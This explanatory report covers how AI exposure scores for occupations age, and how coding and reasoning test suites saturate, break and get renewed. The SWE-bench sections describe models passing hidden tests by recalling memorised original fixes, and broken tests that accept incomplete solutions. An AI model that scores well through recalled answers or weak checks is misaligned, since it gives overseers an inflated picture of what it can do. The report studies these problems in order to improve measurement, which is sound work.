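The earlier example of an invented records assistant shows how this affects an occupation's score. The job has two core tasks, summarising reports (E1) and searching the organisation's files (E2), and two supplemental tasks, looking up news (E2) and repairing shelves (E0).

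| Labels used | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| File search becomes E1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| News search becomes E1 as well | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When file search becomes E1, alpha doubles from 2/6 to 4/6, beta rises from 3.5/6 to 4.5/6, and zeta stays at 5/6. Using the same labels, one researcher could report alpha and conclude that exposure had doubled, while another could report zeta and conclude that it hadn't changed.

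In the last row all three scores are equal, because no task still needs extra software. So a zeta from 2023 was in effect a forecast of what alpha would become if people built all the software that the raters had imagined. That forecast is wrong if some of the software never works, or if models learn to do tasks that the raters labelled E0. Alpha goes out of date much sooner, because it counts only what the model could do by itself in early 2023.

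### A different system in the rubric

Researchers can also change a label without any change in AI, by having raters imagine a different system. Eloundou and colleagues didn't tie their rubric to one model. When their raters worked, ChatGPT offered GPT-3.5 models but not yet GPT-4. Still, what the researchers had seen of GPT-4 strongly motivated the study. Mouchel and colleagues later had their raters assume a 2026 agent, which is one reason their newer index puts far fewer tasks at E2.

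The rubric's baseline worker can change too. The 2023 raters compared a worker who had the model with one who had a laptop and the usual software. If the usual software now includes an AI assistant, a rater who applies the old wording literally will find less time to save, and some scores should go down. Those lower scores would not show a decline in what AI can do.

### Changes in the tasks

Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in release 27.2 of O\*NET. The database has since reached release 31.0, dated August 2026 on O\*NET's *What's New?* page.

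Most of the revisions concern how much each task matters in a job. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new ratings of tasks' relevance, importance and frequency for 90 occupations in release 28.0, 80 in release 29.0 and 78 in release 30.0. Release 31.0 added new ratings for 205, according to O\*NET. If no occupation was updated twice, that makes 453, about half of the total. New ratings can turn a supplemental task into a core one, which doubles its weight in the exposure formulas even though its label stays the same.

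Release 29.0 also raised the minimum relevance rating a task needs to stay on O\*NET's list from 10% to 25%. A 10% rating means roughly that one worker in ten reported doing the task. The change affected 466 tasks in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations that were already getting new ratings. The current list is 427 tasks shorter than the one rated in 2023, and the new minimum probably accounts for much of the difference.

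If the records assistant's shelf repairs fell below the new minimum, only three tasks would remain. With the original labels, alpha would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, beta from 0.58 to 0.70 and zeta from 0.83 to 1.00. The occupation would then be "fully exposed", even though neither the AI nor the job had changed.

The list also gains tasks. Between the 2023 ratings and release 30.0, O\*NET used a method that combines AI with human experts to identify tasks involving drones for 55 occupations. Release 30.0 then added or updated what O\*NET calls emerging tasks for 30 occupations, and release 31.0 did so for 49. Tasks added since the 2023 ratings have no rating from that year, so researchers have to rate them themselves or leave them out.

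Some edits change only the wording. In release 28.3, O\*NET revised task statements for 39 occupations to update the language about people with disabilities. Anyone who matches old labels to new tasks by exact text would lose those labels, even though the tasks are the same.

At 80 or 90 occupations a year, O\*NET would take more than a decade to update its full list, although the latest release was much larger. If tax preparers stop filling in forms and start checking drafts that AI has filled in, the database may list form-filling for years afterwards, so a researcher could have up-to-date labels for work that people no longer do.

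### Rating four stages of AI at once

Dominski and Lee (2025) tracked exposure across model generations in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* by having language models rate every O\*NET task once for each of several stages of AI. In November 2026, they and Tyler Boes published a rebuilt version in which the tasks and raters stay the same and only the description of the AI changes. A score therefore can't rise from one stage to the next because of a more generous rater or a new task list, as it can in most comparisons between old and new ratings.

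Dominski, Boes and Lee began with 19,281 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each one into steps, about five per task, and estimated what share of the working time each step takes. This gave 99,157 subtasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then rated each subtask in three ways for each stage:

- A is the percentage of the subtask's time that AI could save.
- B is whether AI could complete the subtask alone to a professional standard.
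- C is whether people keep an advantage over AI, for example because the law requires a person.

B and C are yes-or-no judgments, but weighting the subtasks by time turns them into percentages of the whole task. The exposure score is the average of the three, with C reversed:

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

The researchers averaged the three models' scores for each task, then averaged the task scores within each occupation. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 split preparing a tax return into six subtasks.

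| Tax return | Before chatbots | Chatbots | Reasoning models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, time saved | 21.1 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 55.1 |
| B, done by AI alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| C, human advantage | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Score from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 71.7 |
| Average score from three models | 16.5 | 24.3 | 51.4 | 69.2 |

At the agent stage, the remaining 20% of the time goes to talking to the client (12%) and authorising the return (8%). Claude judged that people keep an advantage in both.

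Its score rises by 29 points between reasoning models and agents. Time saved (A) rises by 7 points, which adds only 2.3 points to the score. The other 26.7 points come from B, because Claude changed its answer from no to yes for four of the six subtasks.

The stage descriptions probably pushed it in this direction. The description of reasoning models ends with "they do not replace the worker's role in the process", and in the description of agents the human moves from operator to supervisor. A rater who takes these sentences at face value has little choice about B. The answer may still be right, since in tests by Han and colleagues GPT-6 completed every return correctly once it could write and repair its own program.

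Across all the work, mean exposure was 12 before chatbots, 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% at the chatbot stage to 41% at the agent stage. Between those two stages, the share grew fivefold while the mean grew by two-thirds, so quoting only the share makes the change look much larger.

### How much the rise from 12 to 45 can show

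The four means cover four different dates, but the models made all the ratings in 2026, Claude in April and the other two in August. They rated the period before chatbots from a written description and already had information about what came later. Dominski, Boes and Lee acknowledge this hindsight. It may lead a model to underrate what people could do with older software, because chatbots proved so useful, or to credit the first chatbots with abilities that only came later. These ratings can't show which happened, because nobody applied the same rubric in 2022.

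The researchers also told the models in the prompts that scores could not fall from one stage to the next, and they raised any rating that broke this rule to the previous stage's level. The rule is reasonable, since a firm that buys a chatbot can keep its old software, but it means that the upward direction is an assumption and only the size of the rise is a result. It also treats errors unevenly, because a chatbot rating that is too high sets a minimum for every later stage, while one that is too low can be corrected at later stages.

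The level of the score also depends on whether raters account for obstacles to adoption. They gave two versions of A and B, one for the technology alone and one that allowed for costs, regulation and employers' readiness. The published score uses the second version, which is lower. Averaged over individual tasks, agents score 43.6 with these obstacles and 55.4 without them. This gap of about 12 points is larger than the difference between reasoning models and agents, which is less than 9 points in either version. The two versions still rank tasks in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96 at every stage.

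Splitting tasks into steps raised the scores too. When the same three models rated each task as a whole, their mean scores for agents were between 2 and 14.5 points lower. Including a fourth rater, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would have lowered the mean by about four points but barely changed the order of occupations.

### The same stages, rated a year earlier

The July 2025 version is a useful comparison because it covers the same progression of AI. It has five stages because models that handle images have their own stage. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated what percentage of each task AI could do, without first receiving a fixed list of subtasks.

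| Stage | July 2025, GPT-4o | July 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 25 | 31 | 12 |
| Chatbots | 33 | 42 | 27 |
| Models that handle images | 48 | 56 | Included with chatbots |
| Reasoning models | 64 | 71 | 36 |
| Agents | 81 | 84 | 45 |

The score in the bottom row fell by almost half in 16 months because the measurement changed, not because agents became less capable. The earlier ratings left out regulation and organisational obstacles, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 score without obstacles is still only 55. The newer score also counts whether people keep an advantage, and different models did the rating. Agents were not yet widely available in mid-2025, and Dominski and Lee called that stage a forward-looking measure of theoretical exposure, so the 2025 ratings may have been based on better agents than the ones that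 arrived. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The two versions also differ in their findings about employment. In 2025, Dominski and Lee compared US survey data from the winter of 2022–23 with data from two years later. For every 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure between the first and third stages, employment fell by 5.6% with GPT-4o's ratings and 8.5% with Claude's, relative to less exposed occupations. Unemployment rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. These links appeared only after they adjusted for workers' backgrounds, and without any adjustments the link with employment was close to zero. They didn't present the results as proof that AI caused the losses.

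The 2026 version uses new exposure scores and survey data from 2017 to mid-2026, and its employment findings differ from those of the 2025 version. The 2025 figures come from a method the researchers have since replaced, so they are no longer the current estimate.

### Does the order last longer than the level?

A correlation can show whether old scores still put occupations in roughly the right order, but not whether their level is right.

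Dominski, Boes and Lee compared several measures with survey data on whether US workers use generative AI at work. The survey had four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and the comparison covers the 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents.

| Measure | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| 2023 zeta score | 0.73 |
| New score, agent stage | 0.57 |
| New score, change from before chatbots to agents | 0.71 |
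| New score, change from before chatbots to reasoning models | 0.74 |

The 2023 score predicts AI use two or three years later about as well as anything made with 2026 models. With 141 occupations, the differences between 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74 could easily be chance. Adding the new change up to the agent stage raises the share of variation explained from 54% to 55%, and adding the change up to reasoning models instead raises it to 58%.

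The low figure for the agent stage is more surprising, since it is the most up-to-date of the four measures. It is probably low because the measure includes work that older software could already do. In Claude's 2025 ratings, most of the 40 occupations whose exposure had grown least were manual, but the list also included data entry keyers, bookkeeping clerks and credit analysts. Firms had automated much of that kind of work before chatbots existed, so a high score for it doesn't mean workers have a reason to use generative AI. Subtracting the pre-chatbot score removes this work from the measure.

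Raters using the 2023 rubric made a similar subtraction, though not as a separate stage, because they judged how much time a language model would save a worker who already had the usual software. This probably explains why zeta correlates at 0.90 with the change in the new score. Zeta and that change are nearly the same measurement, made three years apart with different raters.

The evidence that the ranking of occupations stays accurate longer than their scores is fairly good, but limited. The comparison uses zeta, which should age best of the 2023 scores because it already counted software that people had yet to build, and it doesn't include alpha. Reported use is also a coarse test, because a worker who uses a chatbot once a week counts the same as one who uses it all day, and a measure can do well largely by separating desk jobs from manual ones. Zeta also can't rank the 15 occupations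 that tie at the top.

For some purposes, such as studying this year's employment figures, an older score may also be more useful than one for this year's best agents. People take time to adopt a technology, so what they do now may reflect what AI could do a year or two ago. In the 2025 version, Dominski and Lee found that changes in employment and unemployment were most strongly linked to the earliest step, from older software to the first chatbots, especially in Claude's ratings. They took this as a sign of slow adoption.

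### Who still uses the 2023 scores

Lund and colleagues at the AI company Cohere mapped a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the 2023 scores. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) adds that the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the European Parliament have cited the original paper, and that US Senate proposals refer to it.

Whether the age of the scores matters depends on how each study uses them. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to choose occupations for a study of chatbots in Danish workplaces. They needed to know only roughly which jobs were most exposed, and the 2023 scores are probably still good enough for that. Their bigger problem was that some American occupations have no clear Danish equivalent, which narrowed what they could study. Manning and colleagues combined exposure with a measure of how easily workers could adapt to losing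 their jobs, and found that highly exposed workers tend to be better able to adapt. This finding also depends mainly on how occupations rank by exposure.

Klein Teeselink and Carey used beta scores to compare job adverts in 39 countries, and found a 6.1% fall in adverts for highly exposed occupations. The age of the scores matters more here because the order of occupations by beta can change. Once the added software exists, an occupation with only E2 tasks goes from a beta of 0.5 to 1, while one split evenly between E1 and E0 stays at 0.5. A study that uses the old scores still treats the two occupations as equally exposed.

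The best-known figure, that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, is an estimate of the level of exposure in early 2023. A policy paper that gives it in the present tense is making a claim about current exposure that the estimate can't support.

Old labels can also be hard to spot. According to Lund and colleagues, a 2026 study of career paths by Heck and colleagues draws on the 2023 scores only through the work of Manning and colleagues and Anthropic's study of observed exposure. The career study cites recent publications, but some of the judgments in them, including the E0 labels in Anthropic's measure, are about a model from early 2023.

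As a remedy, Lund and colleagues recommend measures that researchers keep up to date. One of their examples is the link with employment that Dominski and Lee reported in July 2025. Dominski and Lee replaced that version five months after the recommendation. Updated measures should work this way, but people who cite one have to give its version as well as its name.

### What does a 26% capability gap mean?

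Lund and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how far AI has advanced since 2023. GPT-4 scores 126, and they estimate that the best models scored about 26% higher by mid-2026. Cohere mistakenly describes this as a gap of roughly 26 percentage points. The index isn't a percentage, and a 26% rise from 126 is about 33 points, to about 159.

The 26% has a more basic problem. Like the Celsius scale, the index has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where Epoch AI set the scale. Epoch put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could just as well have chosen 30 and 50. GPT-4 would then have scored 26 and the best models about 59, a rise of about 126%. Adding 1,000 to every original score would have made the rise about 3%.

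Differences between scores are meaningful. The 33-point gap is about 1.6 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, regardless of where Epoch put the zero. By Epoch's formula, a model at 126 should score about 17% on the machine-learning suite WeirdML, and a model at 159 about 75%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, the expected score rises from about 2% to about 95% over the same gap. These changes are much larger than "26%" suggests, and their size depends on the test.

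The starting point is open to question too, since Lund and colleagues use the score of GPT-4 and not that of GPT-3.5.

Even a well-chosen capability gap wouldn't be enough to correct the exposure scores. The progress behind those 33 points leaves a dishwasher's tasks at E0, and a task that was already E1 can't go any higher. Almost all of the correction falls on tasks labelled E2 and on office tasks that the 2023 raters thought AI couldn't speed up, and the number of these tasks varies widely between occupations. The only way to find out how much each occupation's score should change is to rate the tasks again, which has become cheap. The ratings behind Dominski, Boes and Lee's score covered every task at all four stages with three models and cost $520.

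## Why do test suites stop separating new models, and how are they renewed?

New exposure ratings for every O\*NET task can cost a few hundred dollars. A new test suite costs far more, because people have to write the tasks and check that the grading is fair. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 150 coding tasks that each took an experienced programmer more than 40 hours to build. The coding company Cognition released the suite in June 2026 and replaced it with a harder version less than five months later.

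Test suites stop separating new models because the models solve nearly all the tasks, or because the tasks were in their training data. A suite can also have faulty answer keys, or a test setup that no longer matches how people use the models. Solving nearly all the tasks is at least a sign of progress, but the other problems can raise or lower a score without anyone noticing.

### Ceilings

A suite reaches its ceiling when models solve nearly all of it. Item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a formula for how much a task still tells testers about a model's ability:

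information = a² × P(1 − P)

P is the model's chance of solving the task, and a is the slope. The term P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where it equals 0.25. For a task that a model solves 98% of the time, it is 0.0196, so testers learn only about a thirteenth as much from the task as they would if the model solved it half the time.

When a model's ability rises slightly, its success rate rises about 13 times as much on a task it solves half the time as on one it solves 98% of the time. Results on the easier task are less noisy, but that only partly makes up for the smaller rise. The last column of this table gives the number of tasks that would measure ability as precisely as 100 tasks with the same slope that the model solves half the time.

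| Success rate | P(1 − P) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

A task that models solve 2% of the time is as uninformative as one they solve 98% of the time. But the harder task may become useful when better models arrive, while the easier one is useful only for testing weaker models.

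OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the ExploitBench suite. A better model could score at most two points higher on the first and no higher on the second.

Part of a test suite can be close to its ceiling even when the average score is much lower. When FrontierCode came out, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply that it scored about 87% on the easiest 50, so a third of the suite was already close to its ceiling at release.

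### How quickly suites saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based suites. They call a suite saturated when its leading models score too close together to tell apart. Their index, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

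Of the 60 suites, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high. The share was 42.9% among suites up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant, but many suites had stopped separating the leading models within two years.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers measured uncertainty. They treated a suite of n tasks as if it had only √n, so that a few very large suites wouldn't dominate the results. For a suite of 500 tasks on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, their method gives a saturation of 0.77, but counting all 500 tasks would give 0.003. When they tried counting every task, the suites' ranking by saturation barely changed, but only 18% of the suites stayed in the same saturation band (out of five).

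The index also counts suites on which every leading model is stuck at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it can end when a new kind of model is released.

They found that suites written by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Keeping the tasks private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 suites were private, so this is weak evidence. The result is still plausible, because secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the tasks.

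### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had a ceiling well below 100% because many of its tests were wrong. OpenAI released this suite of 500 programming tasks in August 2024. Each task comes from a real change to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it can't see. To choose the 500, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older suite and removed those that seemed unfair.

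In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible for anyone to solve as written.

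In 49 of the 82, the tests required some detail of the original programmer's solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name. In another 26, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't mention. For example, a programmer had fixed three problems in a mathematics library at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. The other seven had various faults.

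The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the suite, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best model scored less than three points below that. This ceiling is approximate, because models can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, and the engineers didn't check the remaining 362 tasks.

Models can also pass a faulty test if they have memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

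To find out how common this was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question three models about them for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least some solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's ID alone. GPT-5's questions could have given the answers away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

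Faulty tests lower scores and remembered solutions raise them, so the total can look reasonable even when both problems are serious. Near the ceiling, remembering the original fix may be the easiest way left to gain points. A rise from 81% to 85% could then come mainly from more memorisation. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the suite and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

SWE-bench Pro was also useful only briefly. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a partly automated review flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

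If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

Both suites reuse tests that programmers wrote to check their own changes, and such tests are often a poor way to grade someone else's solution.

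### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition had the maintainers of 36 open-source projects write the tasks and grading rules for FrontierCode. Maintainers decide which changes to merge (accept into the project), and the suite tests whether they would merge the model's code. Lu and colleagues cite METR experiments in which models with high scores on older suites often wrote code that maintainers would reject.

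Each task has blocking criteria, which cover anything that would make a maintainer refuse the change. A solution that fails one of them scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, only affect how many points a passing solution gets.

Some of the checks address the faults in SWE-bench Verified. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to it. The checks also include submitting deliberately bad solutions to see whether they pass, then unusual but valid ones to see whether the grading wrongly rejects them.

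One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the solution fails because if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these messages would move.

That is a fair objection, but the task description doesn't mention long warnings, and OpenAI counted unstated requirements as faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Still, a careful programmer could work out this requirement from the code, unlike the requirement that a function be called `get_annotation`, which nobody could infer. For requirements between these two cases, the maintainer has to judge how much a model should infer, and another maintainer might judge differently.

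Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps the first version's merge standard and makes it stricter. The tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug also fixes it in related code. Cognition ran eight models on both the new suite and version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
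|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The new version separates the models much better. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, even though no model scored close to 100% on the old version.

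Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points while Kimi K3 lost more than 26, so no simple correction would convert one column's scores into the other's. SWE-2 also fell from third place to sixth. Scores on version 1.1 were close together, so SWE-2 may have ranked too high by chance, or the new criteria may reward something it does badly.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. But this also prevents outsiders from auditing the suite the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, even though Cognition sells its own coding agent.

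### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

A suite with sound, secret tasks can still give misleading scores if the software around the model limits the model's performance. In March 2026, the ARC Prize organisation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%.

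| When | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The spring score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. The November scores are ARC Prize's figures, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

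OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the models' low scores to two settings in the standard setup. One discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some brief notes. The other deleted the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text.

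OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one setup for every company's models to keep the comparison fair. Both positions make sense. Someone choosing a product wants to know how well the model works with the product's features, but a ranking is hard to interpret if each company's model is tested with different features.

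ARC Prize now reports scores on both the standard and adapted setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores at six levels of reasoning effort. On the adapted setup they all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the suite can't show whether more reasoning helps. On the standard setup they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, but part of that variation must come from how well the model takes notes. The model also scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning effort (17.5%), which would be odd if the score measured only puzzle-solving.

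GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% come from different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain for a few months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap between Astra's two scores to the harness, the software around the model.

A good setup can also greatly improve a smaller model's results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a compressed open model on a single graphics chip with no internet access. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The competition had its own conditions, so this score doesn't show that the system beats GPT-6.2 Astra.

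The previous suite in the series, ARC-AGI-2, also stopped separating new models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

### Removing questions

The easiest way to renew a suite is to remove the questions that no longer help separate models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a paper in early 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026.

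The 74.2% and 68% scores come from different models as well as different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show how much harder HLE-Diamond is. Even for a single model, removing questions can raise or lower the score.

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong answers in the key. A model gets 80% of the other 900 right and is marked wrong on all 100 faulty ones, so it scores 72%. If the makers remove the faulty questions, the model's score rises to 80%. If they also remove 300 questions that every leading model gets right, it has 420 correct answers out of 600, or 70%. This is close to the original score, but the remaining questions are sound and still separate models.

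Removing questions can't make a suite harder than its hardest questions, and having fewer questions widens the margin of error. It can also bias the comparison against the models whose answers guided the selection. If the makers drop questions because certain models got them right, those models lose credit for lucky guesses as well as for questions they could answer without guessing, while models released later keep credit for their lucky guesses.

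### Linking the old scale to the new one

When most tasks are new, the old and new scores need a common scale. The usual method is to keep some old tasks in the new version and compare their difficulty on both scales. In item response theory the zero point is arbitrary, so the same task can have a difficulty of 1.2 on one scale and 0.2 on the other without becoming easier.

This table shows five invented tasks that appear in both versions.

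| Shared task | Old scale | New scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| E | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The shared tasks average 1.0 higher on the old scale, so testers add 1.0 to every score from the new version. A new model with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale has an ability of 2.5 on the old one, so testers can compare it with models from years before.

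This works only if the shared tasks are as hard for the new models as for the old ones. Suppose tasks B and D have leaked into the new models' training data, which makes each look 1.5 easier. Their difficulties fall to −1.9 and −0.7, the average on the new scale falls to −0.4, and testers add 1.6 instead of 1.0. Every new model then scores 0.6 too high, even on tasks that never leaked.

Testers can catch this by checking each task's difference separately. Tasks B and D would now show differences of 2.6 and 2.4, while the others stay close to 1.0, so it would be sensible to leave those two out. But if all five tasks had leaked to the same extent, the differences would agree and testers would miss the error. That is a good reason to keep some shared tasks secret from the start.

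Adding a constant also assumes that units are the same size on both scales. In the table, the shared tasks span 2.0 units on the old scale and 1.8 on the new, which is close enough for a rough link. If they spanned only 1.0 on the new scale, one new unit would equal two old ones, and testers would have to double the new scores before adding the constant.

Shared tasks also need to be of medium difficulty, because a task's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model solves it. When models improve quickly, a task that was hard for the old ones may be trivial for the new ones. Rerunning some older models on the new version helps, because they can still fail the shared tasks. It also checks the link directly, since an old model should get about the same score on both versions after the adjustment. If some models gain and others lose, as they did between the two versions of FrontierCode,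 the new version may measure a different mix of abilities, which adjusting all scores by a constant can't correct.

The test setup also has to stay the same. If it changes, testers should run the old tasks on both setups before changing the tasks, as METR did when it changed its testing software.

### Secret tasks, dates and triggers

Secret tasks are useful even in a mostly public suite, because a model that does much better on the public tasks than on secret ones of similar difficulty was probably trained on some of the public ones. But the tasks become less secret with use, since anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the company the tasks. Test makers therefore need a supply of new tasks. They can publish the old ones after retiring them, so that outsiders can check them for faults.

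Each release of a test suite needs a version number and a date, and each score needs to be reported with both, along with the setup. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* includes the version in its title. Without the version number, a reader could mistake the difference between Claude Opus 5.5's scores of 54.6% and 45.5% for a decline in the model.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide, while still designing a suite, what will lead them to revise or retire it. Otherwise they might leave the suite alone while their own model leads, and find fault with it only when a competitor's model overtakes theirs.

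One possible rule is to add harder tasks once the best model solves 90% of the suite, since a task with a 90% solve rate gives only about a third as much information as one with a 50% solve rate. Another is to audit the suite when scores level off below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The audit should also include a random sample of the tasks that models pass. OpenAI's first audit looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find many tests that reject correct solutions but was likely to miss tests that accept incorrect ones.
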